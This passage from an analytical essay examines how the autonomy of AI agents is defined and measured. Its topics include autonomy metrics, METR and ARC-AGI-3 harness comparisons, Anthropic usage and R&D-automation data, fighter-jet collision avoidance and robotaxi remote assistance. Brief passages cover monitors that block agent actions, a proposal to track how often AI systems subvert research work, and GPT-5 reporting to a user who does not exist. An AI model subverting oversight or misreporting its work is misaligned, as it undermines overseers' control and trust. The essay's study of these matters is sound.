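An analyst could, for example, predict D's daily payments from earlier days' invoices. If adding D's own earlier payments as a predictor reduced the error variance from 4 to 1, D's G-autonomy would be ln 4, or about 1.39. If adding them made no difference, D's G-autonomy would be ln 1, or zero.

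Seth tested the measure on a simulation of predators and found that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later proposed a reformulation in their work on causality between groups of variables. Seth's approach is closely related to the one based on entropy. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth) shows that Granger causality matches transfer entropy, its counterpart in information theory, when the variables follow normal distributions. The same argument applies to autonomy, because Bertschinger's measure and Seth's both quantify what a system's own past adds to a prediction.

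G-autonomy is undefined for the two switches. B's past predicts A without error, which leaves no error to reduce, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. A more practical problem is that the result depends on which outside variables the analyst has recorded. Suppose most suppliers send invoices on the first of the month. If the analyst leaves the invoices out, D's monthly burst of payments will seem to come from D's own past, although the suppliers' billing schedule produces it.

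### What the candidate measures pick up

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared many proposed measures of autonomy on simulated agents whose inner workings she knew completely. The agents were tiny neural networks with at most four hidden units between their sensors and motors. They evolved to follow a path on a grid, where symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easiest of three conditions, the symbols always meant the same thing. In the other two, their meaning changed from trial to trial, so an agent usually had to work it out and remember it. She ran 50 independent evolutions for each condition and compared the 97 resulting agents that completed every path.

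Bertschinger's measure, applied to observed behaviour and four steps of sensor input, gave about zero bits in the easiest condition and about one bit in the other two. It barely varied within each condition, even though the networks had evolved quite different wiring. Albantakis suggests that in the condition with two changeable symbols, the one bit was the memory of which symbol meant left. The agent got this information from its environment, so the score might fall to zero if the calculation included more of the past. She warns that, with a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise in the agent's units.

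For a causal version of the measure, Albantakis set the agents' units to every possible state instead of only watching them. The results varied a great deal within each condition. Another measure, the hidden units' share in directly causing an agent's movements, didn't correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. She sorts the candidate measures into three groups: how far a system determines its own states, how far it forms a unit separate from its environment, and how far its actions come from within.

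Albantakis concludes that two systems with the same behaviour can differ widely in autonomy. This follows if autonomy is a matter of inner causes, but it would make little sense to a manager choosing between two invoice systems that make the same payments with the same amount of help. The conclusion also depends on measurements that are feasible only for toy systems. A computer can try all 4,096 states of a network of twelve on-off units, but D's context can contain far more different texts than anyone could test.

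A system whose actions are caused more from within is also not necessarily better at its task. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, evolved similar agents to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. They traced the causes of each movement back through the network to see whether those causes lay in the sensors or in the hidden units. In agents that evolved with one sensor instead of two, the hidden units accounted for a larger share of the direct causes of movement, but these agents performed worse on average. Likewise, if the office removed D's order search, D would depend more on its memory and less on fresh information, but it would not become better at paying invoices.

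### Why a clock scores

Bertschinger's measure doesn't account for what a system does, so it ranks a clock above any system with only a few states. A clock's hour hand moves through twelve positions without any input, and each position determines the next. The measure therefore gives it log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, more than it gives the two switches. It does exclude a stone, whose state never varies, and a die, whose last roll reveals nothing about the next.

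A clock set an hour slow stays slow. It runs in a closed cycle but does not pursue a goal, so nothing in it corrects the error. Biehl (2018) distinguishes these ideas in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. He follows earlier writers in treating agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. His criterion for an entity is that every part makes every other part more probable, and he points out that soap bubbles meet it without being agents. He also defines action and perception mathematically but leaves out the pursuit of goals.

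### A test for adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their way of choosing actions, if those actions influenced the world differently. A clock does not meet this definition. Neither does a rock that happens to fit a pipe and blocks the water perfectly, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

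The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because of ice it reaches the square it intended with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, so going right finds it with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with a probability of 0.3. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. It will also learn to go left if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

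A change in behaviour alone is not enough, since a steel rail also responds to its surroundings when it expands in the sun. Kenton and colleagues therefore cut causal connections and check whether the response remains. If the mouse's choice had no effect on where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the position of the cheese, whereas the rail would expand even if its length affected nothing else. They also separate goals from means. If finding cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position matters to the mouse only as a way to get cheese.

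They turn these checks into an algorithm that identifies decisions and goals in a causal diagram, and prove it correct under certain assumptions. One assumption is that agents choose optimally in every situation, which no language model does. Without the stricter assumptions, the algorithm can find agents where there are none. For real software, the test is more useful as a plan for experiments than as a proof.

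Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior when its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone fails this test because it would keep switching on and off as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a trained policy generally fails because it no longer changes, while the training process passes.

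In the office, suppose D can reach suppliers by letter or through a web portal, and one day the mail tool starts returning an error every time.

| Boundary drawn around | What happens after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The same text still leads to the same probabilities | Fails |
| D without notes between runs | Each new invoice starts with another failed letter | Fails from one invoice to the next |
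| D with notes | Later runs can start with the portal | Can pass |
| The training process | Training with a broken mail tool would favour the portal | Passes |

The model fails for the same reason as the thermostat. It would produce different output if its input mentioned the fault, but responding differently to different text is part of the policy it already has. D without notes might switch to the portal during a run, after the error message enters the context, but it would forget this and try a letter again for the next invoice. It passes if each step counts as a trial and fails if each invoice does.

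With notes, D combines the same frozen weights with a record of what its actions achieved, and it can adapt from one invoice to the next. If we said that D's policy hasn't changed because fixed code and fixed weights still turn its whole history into its next action, we would have to exclude a mouse too, since its brain follows fixed physical laws while it learns. D could still fail in practice if the model saves a useless note or ignores a good one. The office could find out by disabling the mail tool in a test environment and watching how D handles the next fifty invoices.

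The training process passes more clearly than D, but it is an odd candidate for the autonomous system in the office, because it ended before the office bought access to the model and does not itself pay invoices. Kenton and colleagues include it because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That explains well where a model's tendencies come from, but a criterion for autonomy that counts the creator as part of the system admits almost everything that people design on purpose. Arrangement B would pass together with its programmer, because the programmer would rewrite the workflow if the bank's interface changed.

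The outcome also depends on which variables the investigator puts in the causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses it to support a more general thesis about agency.

### Same behaviour, different value

Moving a boundary can also change quantities that look like objective facts about an agent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows this for reinforcement learning. A central quantity in reinforcement learning is the optimal value of an action, which is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

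Programs that learn to play video games usually shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. One can count the shrinking as part of the agent, which then receives the full image, or as part of the environment, which then supplies a small one. The program runs identically either way, but the optimal values generally differ, because the full image may contain details that affect the expected reward and are missing from the small one.

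In Jiang's smallest example, two situations occur equally often and only one action is possible. The action earns a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learning program can represent only one estimate, 0.5 for both situations. If the boundary lets the agent receive the two situations separately, their true values are 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong for both. If something merges them before they reach the agent, the agent receives one situation with a random reward, and the estimate matches its true value of 0.5.

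This affects what a mathematician can prove about the program. A standard kind of guarantee for such a program has the form

expected reward ≥ best possible reward − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

The number C reflects how well the data covers the possible actions, and is 1 here. The error from limited data, ε, is zero, and ε_approx measures how far the best available estimate is from the true values. With the situations merged, ε_approx is zero, and the program is guaranteed to earn 0.5 on average. With the situations separate, ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because the reward can't be negative, although the program still earns 0.5 on average.

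Jiang rewrites the assumptions rather than trying to find the correct boundary. The new assumptions refer to situations only through the estimates that the program can make, averaged over data it could naturally collect, so his guarantee is the same wherever one draws the boundary.

The office could take a similar approach to its own disputes. Suppose a supplier sends a paper invoice for 180 euros, a scanner turns the amount into text as 130, and D pays 130. If the scanner is part of D, then D misread the invoice, but if it is part of the surroundings, D correctly paid the sum it received. Under either boundary, the supplier is 50 euros short, the error occurred in the scanner, and no clerk approved the payment.

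## What measurements say about the model's share

An evaluator could report how autonomous arrangement D is by counting the invoices it settles correctly without help. She could also measure its freedom from control by counting the decisions it may make without a clerk. One count can change without the other, just as permission can change without capability. Turning C into D raised only the second count.

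Researchers have used at least five methods to measure one or the other.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What the result mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give many models the same tasks | The model | The tasks and, roughly, the scaffold | Success without help |
| Run one model in several scaffolds | The scaffold | The model and the tasks | Success without help |
| Read the code without running it | The code | Nothing runs, so the model's skill plays no role | Freedom from control |
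| Observe real use | Models, products, users and tasks | Nothing | A mixture |
| Rate the work that people and AI do | Models, products, users and tasks | The rating scale | A mixture |

### Changing the model

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can finish alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR assembled 170 tasks and gave them to people and to AI agents, each consisting of a model and a scaffold. It then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

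probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its probability of success is one half. If β were 1, the agent would succeed in one out of five attempts at a task four times as long as its horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may run for only a few minutes.

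METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026, using more tasks. The revised horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 is still large.

The models may not account for the whole difference, because METR does not hold the scaffold strictly constant. It mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain agent loop. Before each action in Triframe, one subagent advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and a third group compares the proposals. The scaffold then runs only the best-rated one. METR measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so those two results differ in both model and scaffold.

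Some readers suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds held the models back. METR (2026) tested this in February by running the same two models in their own companies' products, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To judge whether the differences could be chance, it used bootstrapping, drawing new samples from the existing results many times and recalculating the horizon for each. Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of these samples, which is about even. Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

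METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens. Raising the limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed a preliminary measurement of the horizon. The tests had other weaknesses, since METR's adaptations of the two products were rough and GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did.

The transcripts suggest one reason why the commercial products had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by reporting to a user who did not exist and offering to save the changes. Codex and Claude Code mostly serve people who check the work as it goes along, whereas METR's tasks have no human input. A scaffold that is good for supervised work can still be ordinary when no one is supervising.

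In METR's preliminary results for two further pairings, Opus 4.5 seems to do better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 seems to do better with Triframe. If that holds up, no single scaffold would be fair to both models.

### Changing the scaffold

ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI, has results from the opposite comparison. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

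ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation ran the model in two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, it replaces older material with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

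ARC Prize repeated the comparison at six settings of reasoning effort, which governs how much intermediate reasoning the model writes.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

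The 62.7% and 99.9% in ARC Prize's summary are the best results for their harnesses, but they come from different rows. The effect of the harness alone is the difference within a row, and even the smallest such difference is large. The score also depends on how many actions the model needed compared with a human baseline, so it is not simply the proportion of games solved.

The run also cost less with the Adapter, about $17,300 at maximum effort compared with $26,100 with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

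The same article corrects a widespread comparison, which also appeared in The Next Web's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap of about 92 points reflected a change of harness as well as model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%, a lead of about 55 points.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with Sol in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output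 tokens.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the interface that offers these two settings and recommends them to customers in the same post. But ARC Prize also found a large effect when it later tested Astra.

The scaffold mattered much more here than in METR's test, probably because the two tests changed different things. METR's scaffolds differ mainly in how they organise the work, for example with advisers or to-do lists, while ARC Prize's harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier thinking reaches its next input. D's performance would suffer in the same way if its scaffold deleted the model's reasoning about an invoice after every step and kept only a list of searches and letters.

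The gain is hard to credit to either the model or the harness, because the model produced the extra information in the Adapter. The harness contributed no knowledge of the games, but it kept what the model had worked out, and the model could use it.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness gives the better test. ARC Prize wants a common, minimal interface so that models compete on equal terms, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI answers that it trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained. Both positions are reasonable, but if developers train a model for one kind of scaffold, giving every model the same scaffold favours those that suit it, which makes it hard to isolate the model's contribution. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

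In a third set-up, the PRO-LONG harness, Astra could run its own code. It wrote tools for individual games, including one that solved a maze and one that predicted how patrols would move. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools combined.

### What the benchmarks leave out

METR and ARC Prize test agents without anyone who could approve, correct or stop them. The tests measure success without help, so they don't show how much freedom an agent has when somebody uses it.

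Much of agent evaluation has this limitation. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) group methods for evaluating agents under five dimensions, one of which is autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance. They discuss the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one of the more careful efforts in the field, which runs agents through a common harness on nine benchmarks and accounts for their cost. They object that these benchmarks measure only specific capabilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, rather than the components of the five dimensions. An agent could rank high on the leaderboard without anyone having examined how it behaves when a person is available to guide it.

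Their complaint concerns one leaderboard, but others have made it more broadly. Feng and colleagues write that current evaluation of agents relies mainly on capability benchmarks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says the same of the data on how far AI has taken over AI research, and adds that these benchmarks may not reflect what happens in real laboratories. It proposes other measures, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the work.

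### Reading the code

An agent's software partly specifies how free the agent is from control. In 2025, Cihon and colleagues proposed rating an agent's autonomy without running it, by examining its orchestration code, the program that connects the model to its tools and to people.

In the office example, an inspector would read the code for C and find that every payment request goes to a clerk. She would find the 200-euro limit, the mailbox trigger and the cap of 20 rounds in the code for D. She could then say with confidence that D has more freedom than C, without risking a real payment. METR's method would give C and D the same score if the evaluators took the clerk away from both.

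The inspector would learn nothing about how well the system handles invoices. If the office replaced D's model with a far worse one but kept the orchestration code, the rating would stay the same. The rating method therefore fixes the model's share of the result at zero, just as permission's share is zero in a test where every agent may do as it likes.

Some of the control is also outside the code, for instance in the bank's limit on the account or the model's trained habit of asking before large payments.

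### Observing agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at what people let agents do. It draws on interactions with Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and on 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's public interface, which it could analyse only one at a time.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

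Anthropic argues that this rise was not purely a result of better models, because it did not jump when a new model came out. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since users may adopt a new model gradually. Anthropic lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible causes. The number of users was also growing fast.

Running time is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, so it appears less autonomous. D might pay the paper supplier's invoice in 30 seconds with nobody watching, while a slow program that only formats a document could run for an hour.

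Approval rates are closer to measuring what most people mean by freedom from control. By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users no longer checking every step beforehand and instead watching for trouble. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

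A single measure of autonomy can easily mislead. Experienced users of Claude Code used automatic approval more often, which suggests they gave it more autonomy, but they also interrupted it more often, which suggests they gave it less.

Inspecting the code would not reveal why Claude Code stops on its own. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of these stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

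On the public interface, some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Claude also could not always see whether a person reviewed an agent's work later, so some agents that seemed to act alone might have had human review.

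Claude also rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the two ratings did not rise together. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real, because the model can receive exactly the same request for a simulated trade as for a real one.

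Anthropic compares the length of turns in Claude Code with METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR's is human working time and its own is elapsed machine time, but still concludes that people give models less autonomy than the models could handle.

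The comparison gives that conclusion little support. An agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, so there may be no gap. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to grant a system more latitude. If a system paid half of an office's invoices wrongly, for example, the office would be right to keep the clerk.

Anthropic's evidence from its own staff is more relevant. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, even as the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models, the product and the users all changed over those months, so we can't tell which of them caused the improvement. Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user and the product.

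### Rating who leads the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on how much of the company's own research and development is done by AI, how well people can oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The first of these is a prototype that Anthropic calls the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human in the loop. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

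Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. None of the work it measured was at AL5.

Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research according to the index, but that is not the share it is responsible for. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Claude also contributes to the much larger part where it only collaborates. A task reaches AL4 on the scale only if the AI can do most of it and a person has stepped back from directing it closely, two things that the evaluator in the office counted separately. A rise from 1% to 26% could therefore come from better models, better scaffolds or managers who delegate more.

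The method has weaknesses too. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from internal records, such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

A breakdown by type of work would help. Epoch AI has suggested a common catalogue of research tasks that could separate, for example, writing the code for an experiment from deciding which experiment to run next. If Claude led a quarter of the coding and none of the decisions, that would be very different from leading a quarter of each.

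Anthropic's oversight figures give some idea of the control that remains. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, where a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions made in August. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and sent about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people each week. Most of the checking at this level is therefore automatic, and like D's payment limit, it restricts the agents from outside the model.

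METR published an outside assessment in November 2026, after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI, and were confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

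This supports the view that Claude contributes a great deal, but METR measured the speed of progress, not who controlled the work. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to messier ones. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

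Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models. That conclusion is consistent with an index that has a growing share of work at AL4 and none at AL5.

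### Varying model, scaffold and permission together

An ideal experiment for finding the model's share of a result would change the model and the scaffold separately and then together. The ARC-AGI-3 results come close to this if one treats OpenAI's modified harness and ARC Prize's Provider Adapter as the same scaffold. All four scores below are at maximum reasoning effort.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning retained, with compaction |
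|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two models played different sets of games, so the numbers can only illustrate the arithmetic. The score rises by 85.3 points from the worst combination of model and scaffold to the best. Changing the scaffold first adds 25.0 points, and then changing the model adds 60.3, or 71% of the total. Changing the model first adds 49.4 points, or 58%, and then changing the scaffold adds 35.9. Both calculations are correct. The model's share depends on the order of the changes because the scaffold's effect depends on which model is in it.

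It isn't clear which model gained more from the better scaffold. Astra gained more percentage points, but Sol's score nearly tripled, while Astra's rose by a little more than half. Astra started at 62.7%, so it could have gained at most 37.3 points.

None of these tests varied permission. The office could vary it by trying two models, two scaffolds and three rules for payments: the system may only recommend payments, must ask before making each one, or may pay small sums without asking. Each of the twelve combinations would process the same 400 invoices in a test environment. For each, the office would record how many invoices the system settled correctly, how often a clerk stepped in, and how much money went to the wrong place.

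Such an experiment could show whether approval makes up for a weak model. A clerk's check might prevent many wrong payments with a poor model but only cause delay with a good one. Benchmarks without people cannot measure this, and it is hard to see in records of real use because people tend to grant more freedom to systems they already trust. To separate the effect of approval from that of the model, the office would have to assign the payment rules at random instead of letting each clerk choose. It would also need to run the test long enough for the clerks' habits to settle, since Anthropic's users changed how they supervised Claude Code over hundreds of sessions.

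## Systems that include people or several agents

A person can be a component of a system, so how independent a system is depends on where we draw its boundary. Arrangement C pays an invoice only after a clerk approves it, so it looks less independent than D if the clerk is outside the boundary. If the boundary includes both the software and the clerk, C pays invoices without anyone outside it stepping in. The same is true of an accounts department with fifty clerks and no computer. Operational independence therefore distinguishes one system from another only if the people whose help we count are outside the boundary. Where to place those people is a practical dispute for aircraft, taxis and weapons.

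### Ground-collision avoidance in a piloted aircraft

A fighter aircraft with a pilot in control is not autonomous, but one part of it may be able to fly the aircraft without the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) describes such a part, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot. At the time, most collision-avoidance systems on fighters only issued a warning and depended on the pilot to act.

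The Auto GCAS software continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile it generates from onboard elevation data. Fabara's US Air Force graphic, *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*, shows that when the path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the ground. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* adds that the system first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond.

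The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a training flight in which a student pilot in the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a manoeuvre that reached 8.4 g. The F-16 went into a steep, uncontrolled descent. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft and saved the student's life.

For those seconds the system had operational independence, since nobody was flying the aircraft. Under the Defense Science Board's 2016 description, however, Auto GCAS would be automated rather than autonomous, because it always performs the same roll and pull and does not choose among courses of action. The standard for driving automation excludes emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment, and the same reasoning would exclude Auto GCAS. *Auto GCAS*, published by the system's developer, Lockheed Martin, calls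 the manoeuvre autonomous.

A pilot can cancel the recovery only while conscious, so the software on that training flight became more independent of the student when he or she passed out, even though its code had not changed. This is much easier to explain if autonomy is a relation between two parties than if it is a property of the software alone.

The pilot chooses where the F-16 goes and what it does there, and Auto GCAS has no part in those choices, so the aircraft as a whole is not autonomous. The F-16 is the reverse of arrangement D, in which a model that does nothing by itself is part of a system that can settle an invoice alone.

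Auto GCAS and arrangement C also differ in what happens if the person does nothing. C waits for the clerk's approval, while Auto GCAS proceeds unless the pilot stops it. Each default suits its task, because a payment can usually wait a few days, but an aircraft about to hit the ground needs immediate correction. People sometimes describe both arrangements as having "a human in the loop", which hides this difference.

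### Robotaxis and their remote staff

A robotaxi has no driver on board, but remote staff help it when it gets into difficulty. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles what these staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff can give a truck information or advice, for instance about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

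The letters from Aurora and four other companies show that remote staff do not have the same powers everywhere.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Whether they can move the vehicle themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths around obstacles | Not by driving, but a special tool can prompt a stopped car to leave a high-speed lane at 2 mph; Waymo had used it only in training |
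| Zoox | Assess a scene and suggest a path | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the vehicle's path and nudge it a short distance | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

California's new rules make a legal distinction within this table, between remote drivers and remote assistants. The state finalised them on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and may also give it "revised goals and/or tasks". The department changed both definitions to match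 the SAE standard after companies objected that its earlier wording did not fit industry practice, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

Under this definition, Tesla's staff can become remote drivers, although the Austin service described in Tesla's letter is not subject to California's rules. Waymo's unused tool is harder to classify because a person triggers the movement at a fixed steering angle and the car carries it out. A person can also change a vehicle's goals without becoming its driver, so a vehicle can be legally autonomous in California and have no goal independence.

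#### How much help the cars get

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each week provides over 400,000 rides and drives over four million miles. About half the agents are in the Philippines, according to Waymo's letter, and those who deal with collisions and the police are all in the United States.

These figures rule out the suspicion that remote staff are secretly driving most of the cars most of the time. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of about 11,800 hours a week. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, which is only a guess, they drive for about 200,000 hours a week, or 17 times as long.

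The figures do not show how often the cars need help. The agents' hours come to at most 1 minute and 46 seconds for each of the 400,000 rides. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts seconds, so there could be several in every ride or one in every fifty rides.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven autonomous vehicle companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. It argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo answered that the raw number of requests for help is not material, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before a human agent replies.

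As Waymo rightly argues, a request that nobody needed to answer is little evidence that a car depends on people. The senator had also asked for a figure that avoids this problem, the proportion of sessions that led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo treated that figure as a trade secret. Without it, nobody outside the company can calculate the share of time a Waymo car drives without input, which is the ratio Kugele and colleagues use to grade autonomy.

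#### One word from Michigan

Remote staff can determine what a car does without touching its controls. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an example. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

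This is arrangement B with a person in place of the model, because the agent supplied the label and the car acted on it. The agent's answer mattered more than any steering the car did, but under California's definition the agent was only assisting, and Waymo can truthfully say that its software did all the driving.

The companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. The assurance is more convincing when the advice is a suggested path, which the software can check against its sensor data and reject if a cyclist is in the way. The software has much less information for checking a person's answer to a question, because it probably sent the question when its interpretation of the scene was uncertain.

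Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, while a federal regulator was looking into similar incidents with school buses. Such an update cannot correct an agent who misjudges a picture, but it could make the car stay stopped while a bus's stop arms are out, whatever the agent says. The safety board has not yet determined the probable cause.

#### The vehicle or the service

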